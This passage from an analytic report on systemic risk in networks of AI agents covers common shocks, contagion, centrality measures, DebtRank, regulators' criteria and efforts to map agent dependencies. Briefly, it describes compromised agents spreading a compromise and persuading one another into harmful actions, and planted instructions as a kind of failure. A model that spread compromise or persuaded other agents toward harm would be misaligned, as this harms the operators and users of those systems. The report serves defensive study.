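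Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst, and p is no larger than that share.

In their example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15, and the expected shortfall is the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases, so it adds 0.6 to the average loss of 0.15 that agents have without it. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.75, compared with an average loss of 0.18 over all cases. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as more agents joined. Because these are losses per agent, the total extreme loss with the shock grows in proportion to the number of agents.

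The theorem assumes that a common shock exists and does not derive it from the agents' shared model. It shows that adding agents cannot dilute such a shock, but it does not give the probability of one. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating these probabilities as a largely unsolved problem, because an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none.

Using more models would help if their faults were independent. If half the agents in the example used a second model with its own 3% chance of a shock, the expected shortfall would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten such models, it would be about 0.32.

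Real models may not be independent enough for this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports a test in which seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. By this measure, averaging any number of models would reduce the variance no more than averaging about two independent ones.

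Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether both came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, buying models from several companies would give limited protection. But the seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, and models that make similar trading decisions may not break down in similar ways.

### Contagion between the agents

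Nagaraj and Lee's contagion theorem is the percolation result for a Poisson network. It assumes that every pair of agents has the same small chance of being linked, that each link independently passes on a compromise with probability q, and that the compromise starts at one random agent. At a branching ratio of 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents.

According to the paper's abstract, segmentation (dividing the agents into isolated groups) and heterogeneity (making agents different enough that an attack on one fails on others) both "lower the threshold". A lower threshold would make large outbreaks easier, and the theorem does not support this wording because the critical branching ratio is always one. Heterogeneity reduces q and therefore the branching ratio. Segmentation, as the theorem treats it, only limits how far an outbreak from a single starting point can spread. With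 16 equal groups and a branching ratio of 2, such an outbreak reaches at most about 5% of all agents.

The theorem may understate the benefit of segmentation, because it assumes that agents keep as many links after the division as they had before. If an operator divided a random network into two equal groups and cut the links between them, agents would lose about half their links. The branching ratio would fall from 2 to 1, and no outbreak could reach a fixed fraction of either group. The assumption is more realistic for agents that already have nearly all their links within their own team.

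Segmentation gives much less protection when a compromise starts in several places. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attacker who enters every group at once can still reach the full 80%. A faulty update to a shared model could also start outbreaks in every group.

A compromised agent can also attack by persuasion, talking others into a harmful action. Suppose the branching ratio is 0.8 for technical attacks and 0.4 for persuasion. If every affected agent can spread the harm in both ways, the combined ratio is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. If persuaded agents can pass on only the persuasion, the outcome depends on the larger ratio, 0.8, and the outbreak dies out because that ratio is below 1. If persuasion alone could sustain an outbreak, isolating groups technically would not guarantee a limit on its size as long as all agents could message one another.

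Losses can rise together even among agents that share no model. In another example, each agent's loss includes 10% of its peers' average loss in normal times and 60% under stress. The expected shortfall stays at about 0.29 however many agents there are, while the average loss is 0.17. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents follow their peers more under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models without special instructions relied on their own information more often than human professionals had. No experiment has yet tested the effect of stress.

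Evidence from banking suggests that common shocks usually matter more than contagion. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, which used data on all Austrian banks, found that similarities between the banks' assets were the main source of systemic risk. Contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of the system. Contagion may matter relatively more among AI agents because they can copy errors without limit.

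Nagaraj and Lee point out that totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. As with the shared phrases on Moltbook, an operator would learn more by randomly varying the contact between agents.

### Agents that manage savings

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used a simulated stock market to separate the effect of shared models from that of automated selling. The market contained the shares of 20 large American companies, with returns based on data from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, AI agents managed 5% of the market for their clients.

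Each agent's view of the shares combined its client's circumstances, an opinion specific to its model provider and an opinion common to all providers. Under separate risk rules, half of the agents cut their holdings when the market became volatile, and 30% halved a client's holdings after a loss of 15% from their peak. The agents followed formulas and were not language models, but Kohli based the correlation between providers on the test of seven models. With the market shares of today's chatbots, however many agents there were, their views were equivalent to about two independent ones.

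Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, their trading caused a five-day market fall of more than 0.62% only 1% of the time. This threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The thresholds were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client about once a month.

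Concentration among providers did not make these falls worse. Dividing clients equally among ten providers changed their size by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. An agent that prefers one share to another sells the other to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money within the market. But the risk rules made many agents sell all kinds of shares at once.

Changing the automated selling was much more effective. Spreading each trade over five days reduced the falls by 24%, and giving agents different risk limits reduced them by 52%. Combining both with a cap on the agents' total daily trading reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

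Concentration did matter when one provider made a serious error. Kohli made the agents of one provider falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3% whether or not one provider dominated.

Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding into individual shares, but the evidence is weaker. Dividing clients equally among ten providers produced no clear change in the price distortions of individual shares, but more personal advice reduced the distortions that came from moving money between shares.

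The agents did the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The agents made the slump of 2008 slightly shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. Their effect was almost invisible in ordinary statistics such as annual volatility, which was 19.7% even with agents managing 15% of the market, compared with 19.5% without them.

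Kohli presents these results as qualifying Nagaraj and Lee's work, which recommends limiting dependence on any one model. The two are compatible, since a common shock can come from anything that agents share, including a selling rule. But Kohli's results depend partly on the simulation's design, in which providers influence only the agents' opinions and agents use the same kinds of risk rule whichever provider they have. If language models also decided when to cut risk, agents that shared a model might all sell at once, and concentration could make market-wide falls worse.

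## Measures of which nodes matter most

An operator who cannot provide a backup for every part of an agent ecosystem has to choose which parts to protect first. The most urgent are the systemically important nodes, whose failure would cause large losses elsewhere in the network. Researchers look for these nodes with scores called centrality measures, each suited to a particular way that failures spread.

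A small hypothetical ecosystem shows how much the scores can differ. A language model, M, and a tool server, T, both depend on a login service. M serves agents 1 to 4 and T serves agents 3 to 6, and we assume for now that agents 3 and 4 need both. The login service has only two links, while M and T have five each. But if the login service goes down, M, T and all six agents stop working.

### Degree, betweenness and PageRank

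Degree is the easiest score to calculate. Out-degree, which counts only outgoing links, is the useful version for failures. If each link passes on a failure with probability q, a failed node brings down, on average, q times its out-degree in the first step. Well below the percolation threshold, few failures spread further, so out-degree is a good guide there. It also gives the number of agents that a fault in a shared model can hit at once. But it ignores later steps, which is why the login service, with an out-degree of 2, ranks below M and T, which have 4 each.

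Betweenness counts the shortest routes that pass through a node. For node i it is

C_B(i) = Σ σ_st(i) / σ_st

where σ_st is the number of shortest routes from s to t, σ_st(i) is the number of those that pass through i, and the sum covers every pair of other nodes. This suits overload, because it closely matches the load in Motter and Lai's model. In the small ecosystem, M and T each have a betweenness of 3. The login service has a betweenness of zero, because no route leads into it and so none can pass through it.

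PageRank, which Google adopted for ranking web pages, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it:

PR_i = α Σ_j PR_j / k_j + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers the pages j that link to page i, k_j is the number of links out of page j, and N is the number of pages. The constant α is usually 0.85.

Reversing the arrows can reverse the PageRank ranking. If the arrows run from supplier to dependent, as in the rest of this account, agents 3 and 4 rank highest and the login service ranks lowest. If each agent instead points to what it needs, the login service scores about twice as high as M or T.

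In PageRank, each node divides its score among the nodes it points to, so the measure suits things that are split among recipients, such as money or traffic. It suits errors less well, because every reader of a wrong answer receives the whole error.

### Position in the core

A hub can be a poor place to start a cascade if its contacts lead nowhere. The k-core index measures how deep inside a network a node lies, and an analyst finds it by stripping the network in layers:

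1. Remove every node that has only one link. This may leave other nodes with one link or none, so remove those too, and continue until every remaining node has at least two. The removed nodes have an index of 1.
2. Remove nodes with two links or fewer in the same way. These have an index of 2.
3. Continue with three links, then four, until no nodes remain.

A hub with 50 contacts that have no other links gets an index of only 1. In an isolated group of six nodes that are all linked to one another, every node gets an index of 5.

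In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010), Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues compared the k-core index with degree and betweenness. They simulated simple contagion on networks that included 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and patients in Swedish hospitals. An infected node had one chance to infect each neighbour, as in percolation. Outbreaks that began at nodes with the same degree varied widely in size, and many hubs at the edge of a network infected few others. Outbreaks that began at nodes with the same k-core index were of similar size, whatever the nodes' degrees. Betweenness predicted outbreak size less well than either of the other two measures.

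When Kitsak and colleagues rewired a network at random without changing any node's degree, all the hubs ended up in the core, and degree then measured a node's importance as well as the k-core index did. Percolation theory usually assumes this kind of random wiring, so an analyst who relied on the theory would miss that some hubs are harmless. The starting point mattered much less when the infection passed easily between nodes, because the outbreak then covered most of the network wherever it began.

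The k-core index was less useful for outbreaks that began in several places at once, because nodes deep in the core tend to be close together and infect many of the same neighbours. Outbreaks that began at the nodes with the highest degrees infected more of the hospital network, and those that began at high-scoring nodes with no direct links between them spread the furthest. An operator who expects a common shock to start faults in many places should not rely only on a k-core ranking to choose which nodes to protect.

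### Collective influence

Choosing which nodes to protect is a different problem from finding the worst place for a fault to start. In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal would destroy a network's giant component. If an operator made those nodes immune to a fault, the fault could not spread widely, even if it crossed every link between the remaining nodes.

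Finding the exact answer is impractical in large networks, so they proposed an approximate score, collective influence:

CI(i) = (k_i − 1) Σ_j (k_j − 1)

Here k_i is the degree of node i, and the sum covers all nodes exactly ℓ steps away, a distance the analyst chooses. With ℓ = 1, a hub with 20 contacts of degree 2 scores 19 × 20 × 1 = 380. A node with only five contacts scores 4 × 5 × 30 = 600 if each contact has degree 31. The analyst removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no giant component remains. Recalculating matters because removing one node can make its neighbours much less important.

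Morone and Makse tested the method by removing users from a Twitter network until it broke up. Removing the same number of users by degree, PageRank or k-core index left between 30% and 70% of the network connected, and these methods needed about 50% more removals to break it up. Many of the hubs were linked to one another, so removing each additional hub cut off few new parts of the network. The theory strictly applies only to networks with few short loops, though the method also did well on a network of phone calls among 14 million people in Mexico.

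Morone and Makse also presented their method as a way to choose where to start a spread. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) specifies that this is exactly the same problem as containing a spread only if a node changes once all but one of its contacts have. An agent that accepts a claim after hearing it from two of its ten contacts is far from meeting that condition. Collective influence is therefore much better suited to containing simple contagion than to predicting where complex contagion will start.

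The table gives each score for the small ecosystem, with ℓ = 1. PageRank uses the reversed arrows and counts agent 1 as 1.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | k-core index | Collective influence | Agents stopped by its failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 2 | 0 | 7.0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| M or T | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Agent 3 or 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | only itself |
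| Agent 1, 2, 5 or 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | only itself |

If the login service fails, everything stops, but if agent 3 fails, no other node does. No measure that ignores the direction of links can tell the two apart, because both are linked only to M and T. They therefore have the same degree, k-core index and collective influence.

### DebtRank, step by step

Central banks sometimes test a bank's importance by assuming that it defaults and adding up the assets of the other banks that default as a result. This total excludes any bank that loses 90% of its capital but survives, even though that bank has become much more fragile. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure that includes this damage.

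They began with the impact of bank i on bank j:

W_ij = min(1, A_ji / E_j)

A_ji is the amount that bank j has lent to bank i, and E_j is bank j's capital. If three banks have lent a failing bank 10, 5 and 15, and have capital of 20, 12.5 and 25, the impacts on them are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

Each bank has a level of distress, h, from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (in default). The calculation then runs as follows:

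1. Set h to 1 for the bank that fails and to 0 for the rest.
2. Let the failed bank pass distress to its creditors. Each creditor's h rises by the impact on that creditor multiplied by the failed bank's h, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Let each newly distressed bank do the same to its own creditors at the next step. Once a bank has passed on its distress, it can still receive more but never passes any on again.
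4. Stop when no bank has distress left to pass on. Multiply each bank's h by v, its share of the total economic value in the network, and add up the results for every bank except the first.

The sum is the first bank's DebtRank. It estimates the fraction of the network's value that the bank's failure would affect.

Battiston and colleagues worked through an example with eight nodes, in which every impact is 0.5 and every node holds an eighth of the value.

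| Step | What happens | Total distress outside node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 1 fails | 0 |
| 2 | Node 1 passes 0.5 to each of nodes 2, 3 and 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Node 2 passes 0.25 to node 5, and node 4 passes 0.25 to node 6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Node 5 passes 0.125 to each of nodes 7 and 2, and node 6 passes 0.125 to each of nodes 8 and 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Nodes 7 and 8 have no creditors, so the process stops | 2.5 |

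Node 1's DebtRank is 2.5/8, or about 0.31. A test that counted only defaults would give it zero, since no other node reaches 1.

The rule that each bank passes on distress only once stops losses from circulating endlessly around a loop, but it can leave some losses out. Node 5 receives another 0.125 at step 4, just as it passes on its first 0.25, and the extra distress goes no further. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a second paper called *DebtRank*, corrected this by letting banks pass on every new loss. In the eight-node example, their version gives about 0.36. For 183 European banks between 2008 and 2013, it produced losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as those from the original version. They also found that the banks whose losses did the most harm to others were the most vulnerable to others' losses.

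Both versions make the strong assumption that creditors mark down a loan in proportion to the capital the borrower has lost. Suppose a bank has capital of 4, owes other banks 20 and loses 1. It can still pay everyone in full, so in Eisenberg and Noe's model its creditors lose nothing. In DebtRank, they mark down their loans by a quarter and lose 5 between them. This difference helps to explain why Bardoscia and colleagues found that links between banks multiplied a small shock three to six times, while Glasserman and Young calculated that such links add very little to expected losses. Few lenders would write off a quarter of a loan to a bank that still had three-quarters of its capital, although markdowns did cause much of the damage in the financial crisis. DebtRank is therefore better read as a measure of potential distress than as a forecast of losses.

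### The emergency loans of 2008 to 2010

During the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve's emergency loans to banks peaked at about $1.2 trillion. Battiston and colleagues calculated DebtRank for the 22 institutions that had borrowed the most. The institutions' debts to one another were confidential, so the researchers used their stakes in each other's shares at the end of 2007 instead. They assumed that each institution could at first survive the default of at least five others, and they increased the institutions' impacts on one another as share prices fell.

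The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at the peak, when many of the institutions could each affect more than 70% of the network's value, although none held more than about 10% of its assets. An institution's size was a poor guide to its DebtRank, and the correlation between them was always below 0.4. Small shocks to every institution also grew. When all 22 began with distress of 0.1, total losses ranged from 22% to 65%, depending on the period.

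The network of shareholdings stayed the same throughout, so the rise in DebtRank came entirely from falling share prices. Battiston and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that their network was only a stand-in for the real one. The study shows how the same links become more dangerous as buffers shrink, but it cannot establish which of the 22 institutions was the most dangerous.

*DebtRank-transparency* (Thurner and Poledna, 2013) suggested using DebtRank to change the network. A borrower that defaults does the most harm if its lender's failure would bring down many others. In their simulated economy of 100 banks, any bank that needed a loan therefore had to ask the potential lender with the lowest DebtRank first. This rule reduced the size of the largest cascades from as many as 80 banks to about 40, and banks lent more to one another. A simpler score, which counts all routes out of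 a bank but gives longer ones less weight, worked practically as well.

### Substitutes and the kind of failure

In the small ecosystem, losing M stops four agents because agents 3 and 4 need both suppliers. If agents 3 and 4 instead only looked up product information, which either M or T can provide, losing M would stop only agents 1 and 2. The network diagram is the same in both cases, so every score based on the diagram alone is also the same.

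DebtRank does not solve the problem, even though it allows links of different strengths. Suppose each agent represents a sixth of the total value, and M and T each have an impact of 0.5 on agents 3 and 4. The login service then has a DebtRank of 1, which is correct. But M has a DebtRank of 0.5, equivalent to losing three agents, when it stops only two. Setting those impacts to zero would correct M's score, but agents 3 and 4 would then appear to survive the loss of the login service. Fixed strengths for separate links cannot express an "either will do" rule, because the rule is a property of the agent.

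A planned substitute may also be unavailable when it is needed. Shelby classifies a company's AI systems by what would happen if they stopped. Some are "substitutable", because the company could switch to another model in time, and some are "degradable", because it could fall back on a slower or manual process. The rest are "irreducible". For example, a company might replace its rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then delete the rules, leaving nothing to go back to. Human staff can serve as a fallback only if the company keeps enough of them and they still practise the work.

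The ranking changes again with the type of failure. If T keeps running but sends false product information, it can mislead all four agents that read it, including the two that could work without it. If M and T check their login credentials only once an hour, a ten-minute outage of the login service may stop nothing. A node's importance therefore depends on the type of failure, whether its dependents have substitutes, and the direction the failure travels. An operator may need separate rankings for outages, false information and planted instructions.

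### Removing nodes in a simulation

The most direct test is to remove a node from a model of the network and measure the loss:

1. Draw the links for one kind of failure, and record whether each node needs all of its suppliers, any one of them, or some minimum number.
2. Choose a measure of loss, such as the number of agents stopped or customers left without service.
3. Remove one node and apply the rules repeatedly until nothing else fails. If links pass a failure on only some of the time, run this step many times and record the worst results as well as the average.
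4. Restore the node and repeat the test with the next one.

| What fails | Agents stopped if agents 3 and 4 need both M and T | Agents stopped if either will do |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 6 | 6 |
| M | 4 | 2 |
| T | 4 | 2 |
| M and T together | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows that removing nodes one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, because backups make single failures look mild. When agents can use either supplier, losing only M or only T stops two agents, but losing both stops six. A network of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so an operator might start with nodes that could plausibly fail together, such as two models in the same data centre.

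For spreading behaviour, the equivalent test is to change a node and count how many others follow. In complex contagion, the test requires changing groups of nodes together, because changing a single node often has no effect.

A simulation still depends on the accuracy of the map and the rules. An operator can check the rules for a few important suppliers by switching those suppliers off at a quiet time and seeing what stops. For networks too large to test in full, centrality measures can still produce a shortlist of nodes to remove.

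### How financial authorities choose

Regulators rarely have a complete map, so they rely mostly on simpler indicators. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes a score with five categories, each worth 20%:

- Size, measured by the bank's total exposures.
- Interconnectedness, which covers what the bank has lent to other financial institutions, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
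- Lack of substitutes for its services, such as processing payments.
- Complexity, including its privately traded derivatives and assets that are hard to value.
- Activity across borders, measured by its foreign claims and liabilities.

For each indicator, the supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a large group of banks. A bank with 5% of the group's total exposures gets one percentage point for size towards its overall score. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the totals and the individual banks' figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

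In network terms, the interconnectedness category is close to a weighted degree, in which larger debts count for more. It does not show who the bank's creditors are or how much capital they have. Two banks that owe the same amount can get the same score even if one bank's default would make several creditors fail and the other's would make none fail. But supervisors need only each bank's own totals to calculate the score, whereas DebtRank requires the individual debts, which neither Battiston and colleagues nor Bardoscia and colleagues could obtain.

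A lack of substitutes is also one of the five categories in the Basel score. The login service is so important in the small ecosystem because it lacks substitutes, but a high score in that category could not fully make up for low scores in the others.

The European Union uses a different method for technology companies that serve banks, insurers and other financial firms. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that regulators named the first 19 critical providers on November 18, 2025, using four criteria: the damage that a provider's failure would do to financial services, the importance of the firms that use it, how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), regulators began with the registers of technology contracts that financial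 firms must keep, then assessed the providers and let those they judged critical respond before the final decision.

The assessment has two stages. According to Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 1*, which reproduces part of the EU rules, a provider must normally pass every test in the first stage before regulators consider it in the second. Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2* lists the first-stage tests, which include the share of financial firms that use the provider for critical or important functions and the share of all financial firms' assets that its customers hold. The first share is similar to out-degree, and the second is out-degree weighted by customer size.

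Such a filter could exclude a provider like the login service, whose only direct customers are two other technology suppliers, unless regulators also counted its indirect customers. Unlike the Basel average, a filter does not let a high score on one test make up for a low score on another.

Britain has a similar system, under which the government had designated nine companies as critical third parties by November 2026, including four cloud providers (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on, so in network terms they treat each service, rather than the whole company, as a node. The AWS outage of October 2025 supports that choice, because some parts of AWS kept working.

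## Mapping what deployed agents depend on

Simulating the loss of a node requires a map that includes it, and there appears to be no complete map of any large agent ecosystem. Researchers have mapped parts of these ecosystems from public sources, such as news of deals between companies, the text of skills, lists of tool servers and records of payments. There is less evidence about dependencies closer to the agents themselves.

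### Companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the organisations that build, supply and use AI. The researchers started from 36 large model providers and had a program search Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read the pages and recorded each pair of organisations, the kind of relationship and its direction. This identified about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 documents. The researchers tried to check 50 relationships by hand. They found that 45 were correct in every detail and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page had disappeared.

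An earlier project, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), connected individual models and datasets as well as organisations. Cen and colleagues kept only organisations and, in their analysis, merged DeepMind, Gemini and Alphabet into Google. This hides differences between a company's services, which can fail separately.

Dropping names that rarely appeared left 4,520 organisations to rank. The first four rows of the table compare the 15 with the most links.

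| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Google | NVIDIA | Microsoft |
| Betweenness | Google | NVIDIA | Microsoft |
| PageRank | OpenAI | NVIDIA | Google |
| Organisations within two steps downstream | NVIDIA | Google | Microsoft |
| SpringRank, supply links only | TSMC | Groq | Crusoe |

PageRank scores an organisation by its incoming arrows. Arrows on this map run from supplier to recipient, so OpenAI probably ranks first because of how much investment and computing power it receives, not because many others rely on it. The leaders differ little in how many organisations they reach within two steps. IBM has a third as many links as NVIDIA but reaches 1,545 organisations to NVIDIA's 1,817, probably because one link to a hub puts all the hub's customers within two steps.

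SpringRank places each organisation, as nearly as possible, one rung above those it supplies. The top six all supply chips or computing power. TSMC, which makes chips for other companies, comes first, though it is not among the 15 organisations with the most links. Its position resembles that of the small ecosystem's login service, which had few direct customers but many indirect ones. But SpringRank measures only position, so a cloud company with many competitors can rank nearly as high as a chip maker that nobody could replace.

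Cen and colleagues also found that the best-connected 10% of companies had 80% of the relationships on the map. To measure concentration, they summed the squares of all the companies' shares. The reciprocal of that sum is the number of companies with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. It was 18 for the 740 companies in the hardware part of the map and 28 for the 1,204 in the models part.

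The paper concludes that concentration is rising, since the share held by the top 10% has trended upwards. But the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same level of concentration has also trended upwards, which indicates less concentration. Both measures can rise when many barely connected companies join the map.

Some of the concentration also comes from how the search was done. If every relationship joined one of the 36 starting companies to an outsider, those 36 would hold half of all link-ends, however evenly the rest of the industry was organised. A relationship is also counted again each month a document mentions it, and Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months. On the other hand, Cen and colleagues expect shares of revenue to be more concentrated than shares of relationships.

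To find chokepoints, the study sorted organisations into communities with many links in common and counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic. In hardware, NVIDIA had 165, its nearest rival, AMD, had 48, and TSMC came only eighth, with 27. These counts are weak evidence of chokepoints because they do not show whether customers could switch to another supplier. More than half of all links cross between communities, so the ranking largely repeats the ranking by degree.

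The kind of link also affects which failures can spread along it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the technology company G42. G42 co-founded the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A financial loss could spread around this loop, but a server outage would not spread through the investments.

The map draws on English-language documents that Google returned to a searcher in San Francisco. About 80% of the monthly relationships appear in only one document, while the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership appears in 35 from April 2026 alone. The map omits private contracts, and probably most ordinary customers too, because a firm that pays for a model by the request seldom announces it. It therefore probably understates how many organisations would stop operating if a large model provider failed.

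### Skills and the packages behind them

A skill is a reusable package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to perform a task. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, downloaded 1.43 million public skills in June 2026 and wrote a program to identify each one's dependencies. The program searches a skill's header, instructions and scripts for evidence of dependencies, then repeats the search for each skill and package it finds. They tested it on 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. About 92% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 98% of those that existed.

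About 22% of the skills depended directly on an external service, 15% on a software package and 9% on another skill. Altogether, 37% had at least one of these dependencies, but only 1.40% had a field that could list them. The rest mentioned them in prose or code. Existing scanners for ordinary software found at most two-thirds of the package dependencies in the test.

A skill's name may also not be enough to identify it, because about 59% of skills share a name with at least one other, usually one with different contents. Jia and colleagues used location to tell apart skills with the same name and left doubtful matches off the map.

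They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every skill or package has equally many dependents and 1 if a single one has them all. The coefficient was 0.925 for links to skills and 0.944 for links to packages, compared with 0.87 for npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. But the 20 most-used packages accounted for about 9% of package links and the 20 most-used skills for 14% of skill links, so protecting a handful of hubs would not affect most links.

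Someone who reads only the skill will miss many of the packages it depends on. One skill, for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95, names three other skills and no packages, but those three bring in 1,754 packages. This case is extreme, and most skills bring in few extra dependencies or none. Still, in about 72% of the cases where a skill relied on an npm package, the dependency came through another skill. The package rimraf, which deletes files, appears directly in 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it from other skills.

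Inherited packages can expose many skills to a common shock. Attackers had compromised axios, a package for making web requests. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended on it, 98% of them only through other dependencies. Installation instructions often did not specify a version, so a skill would get whichever version was current. Not all 3,413 had necessarily received the compromised version, but their authors could not easily have known that they were exposed.

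About 30% of the skills with dependencies lead into a loop of skills that refer to one another. One collection contains 140 Bitcoin skills that refer to one another in this way. A fault in any of them could reach all the others, and a developer who repairs one may have to change the rest.

The map leaves out private skills, the language model that runs each skill, and how often agents load each skill. A skill that thousands of agents use daily counts the same as one that nobody has tried. The map also includes optional dependencies, so some of its links could fail without stopping anything.

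### Tools that a model chooses as it runs

Agents often reach external tools or data through servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found 332,130 addresses for remote MCP servers in November 2026. About 30% of these let anyone connect and see what tools they offered, while 159,724 required credentials. The study was a search for advertising, so it recorded what the servers returned but not which agents used them.

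In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. They used a language model to classify the code, after checking its answers against 50 applications they had classified by hand.

Most of the applications (85%) list their servers in a file, but developers have not agreed on a name for it. The most common name, mcp.json, appears in 31% of those applications. JavaScript projects, by contrast, always list their packages in package.json, so a scanner can search for that name. Another 15% of the applications keep the list only in a database or in the browser's storage. A few take a server's address from the command that starts the program, so the address isn't recorded in any file.

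An analyst can learn from the code which tools an agent could use, but needs the agent's logs to learn which ones it used. About 60% of the applications are general-purpose, and their users typically choose which servers to connect after installing the application. The language model then decides during each task which of the available tools to call, and in 63% of the applications it can call any enabled tool without asking the user. About 91% of the applications log at least part of this activity.

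Download counts are a rough measure of how popular an MCP server is. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download records. But a developer who installs a server once and never calls it counts the same as one who calls it all day, and the records leave out servers that users connect through a chatbot's own menu.

### Who calls whom

A company can record much of what its own agents do. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's applications and its MCP servers, with logs that show which applications generate the most traffic. The method in *AgentSpy* (2026) logs system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These calls show which programs an agent starts, files it opens and hosts it contacts, even when it acts through a script. They could therefore reveal that two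 agents use the same file, a link that a record of their messages would miss.

Logs of this kind stop where another agent takes over. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes them from logs of messages and handoffs, which do show links between agents. Even within one system, the evidence may be split across several logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write a separate log, so following a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. If the agents passed an identifier along with each request, all of those logs would contain it and the path would be easy to follow.

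Tracing a request is harder when it leaves the organisation. Neumann and Singh point out that each party typically sees only the components it manages, and that agents may assemble a new chain of suppliers for each task. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating tasks between agents, is designed to keep part of the chain private. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that an agent need not show its tools or memory to the agent that calls it. The caller knows its direct supplier but may not know that this supplier and the intended backup rely on the same model.

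A useful record of a call would identify both agents by permanent IDs, include a single identifier that stays the same through every handoff, and list the model and versions in use. It would also show whether the caller switched to a substitute if the call failed.

Public registries fall far short of this. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for the public files in which A2A agents describe themselves, and found 310. Another registry, ERC-8004, stores agents' identities on blockchains. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities in August 2026, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research that found many to be placeholders. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the registry also holds clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. Feedback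 connects a client to an agent only if the client chooses to leave it, and one blockchain had 62% of the identities and 2% of the feedback.

Payment records are the closest thing to a public measurement of traffic between agents. The x402 protocol lets software pay for a web request in digital dollars, and a blockchain records the payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on one blockchain, Base, over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44 million in total. Activity was highly concentrated, with Gini coefficients above 0.98 for both payers and recipients.

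Most of this was not trade between independent agents. Ling and colleagues traced money into and out of the wallets and found that 21% of payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, which could be one owner inflating the figures or a legitimate platform moving its customers' money. The researchers traced only $188,000 to a service they could name, although up to $20 million might have been genuine.

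Treating the raw payments as two-way links would give a percolation threshold close to zero, largely because of transfers inside clusters. A map built from these payments would also leave out an important supplier, Coinbase, which relays payments from buyers to sellers but is neither itself. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports that Coinbase handled 77 million payments in late 2025, far more than any other relay. An outage there could interrupt a large share of them.

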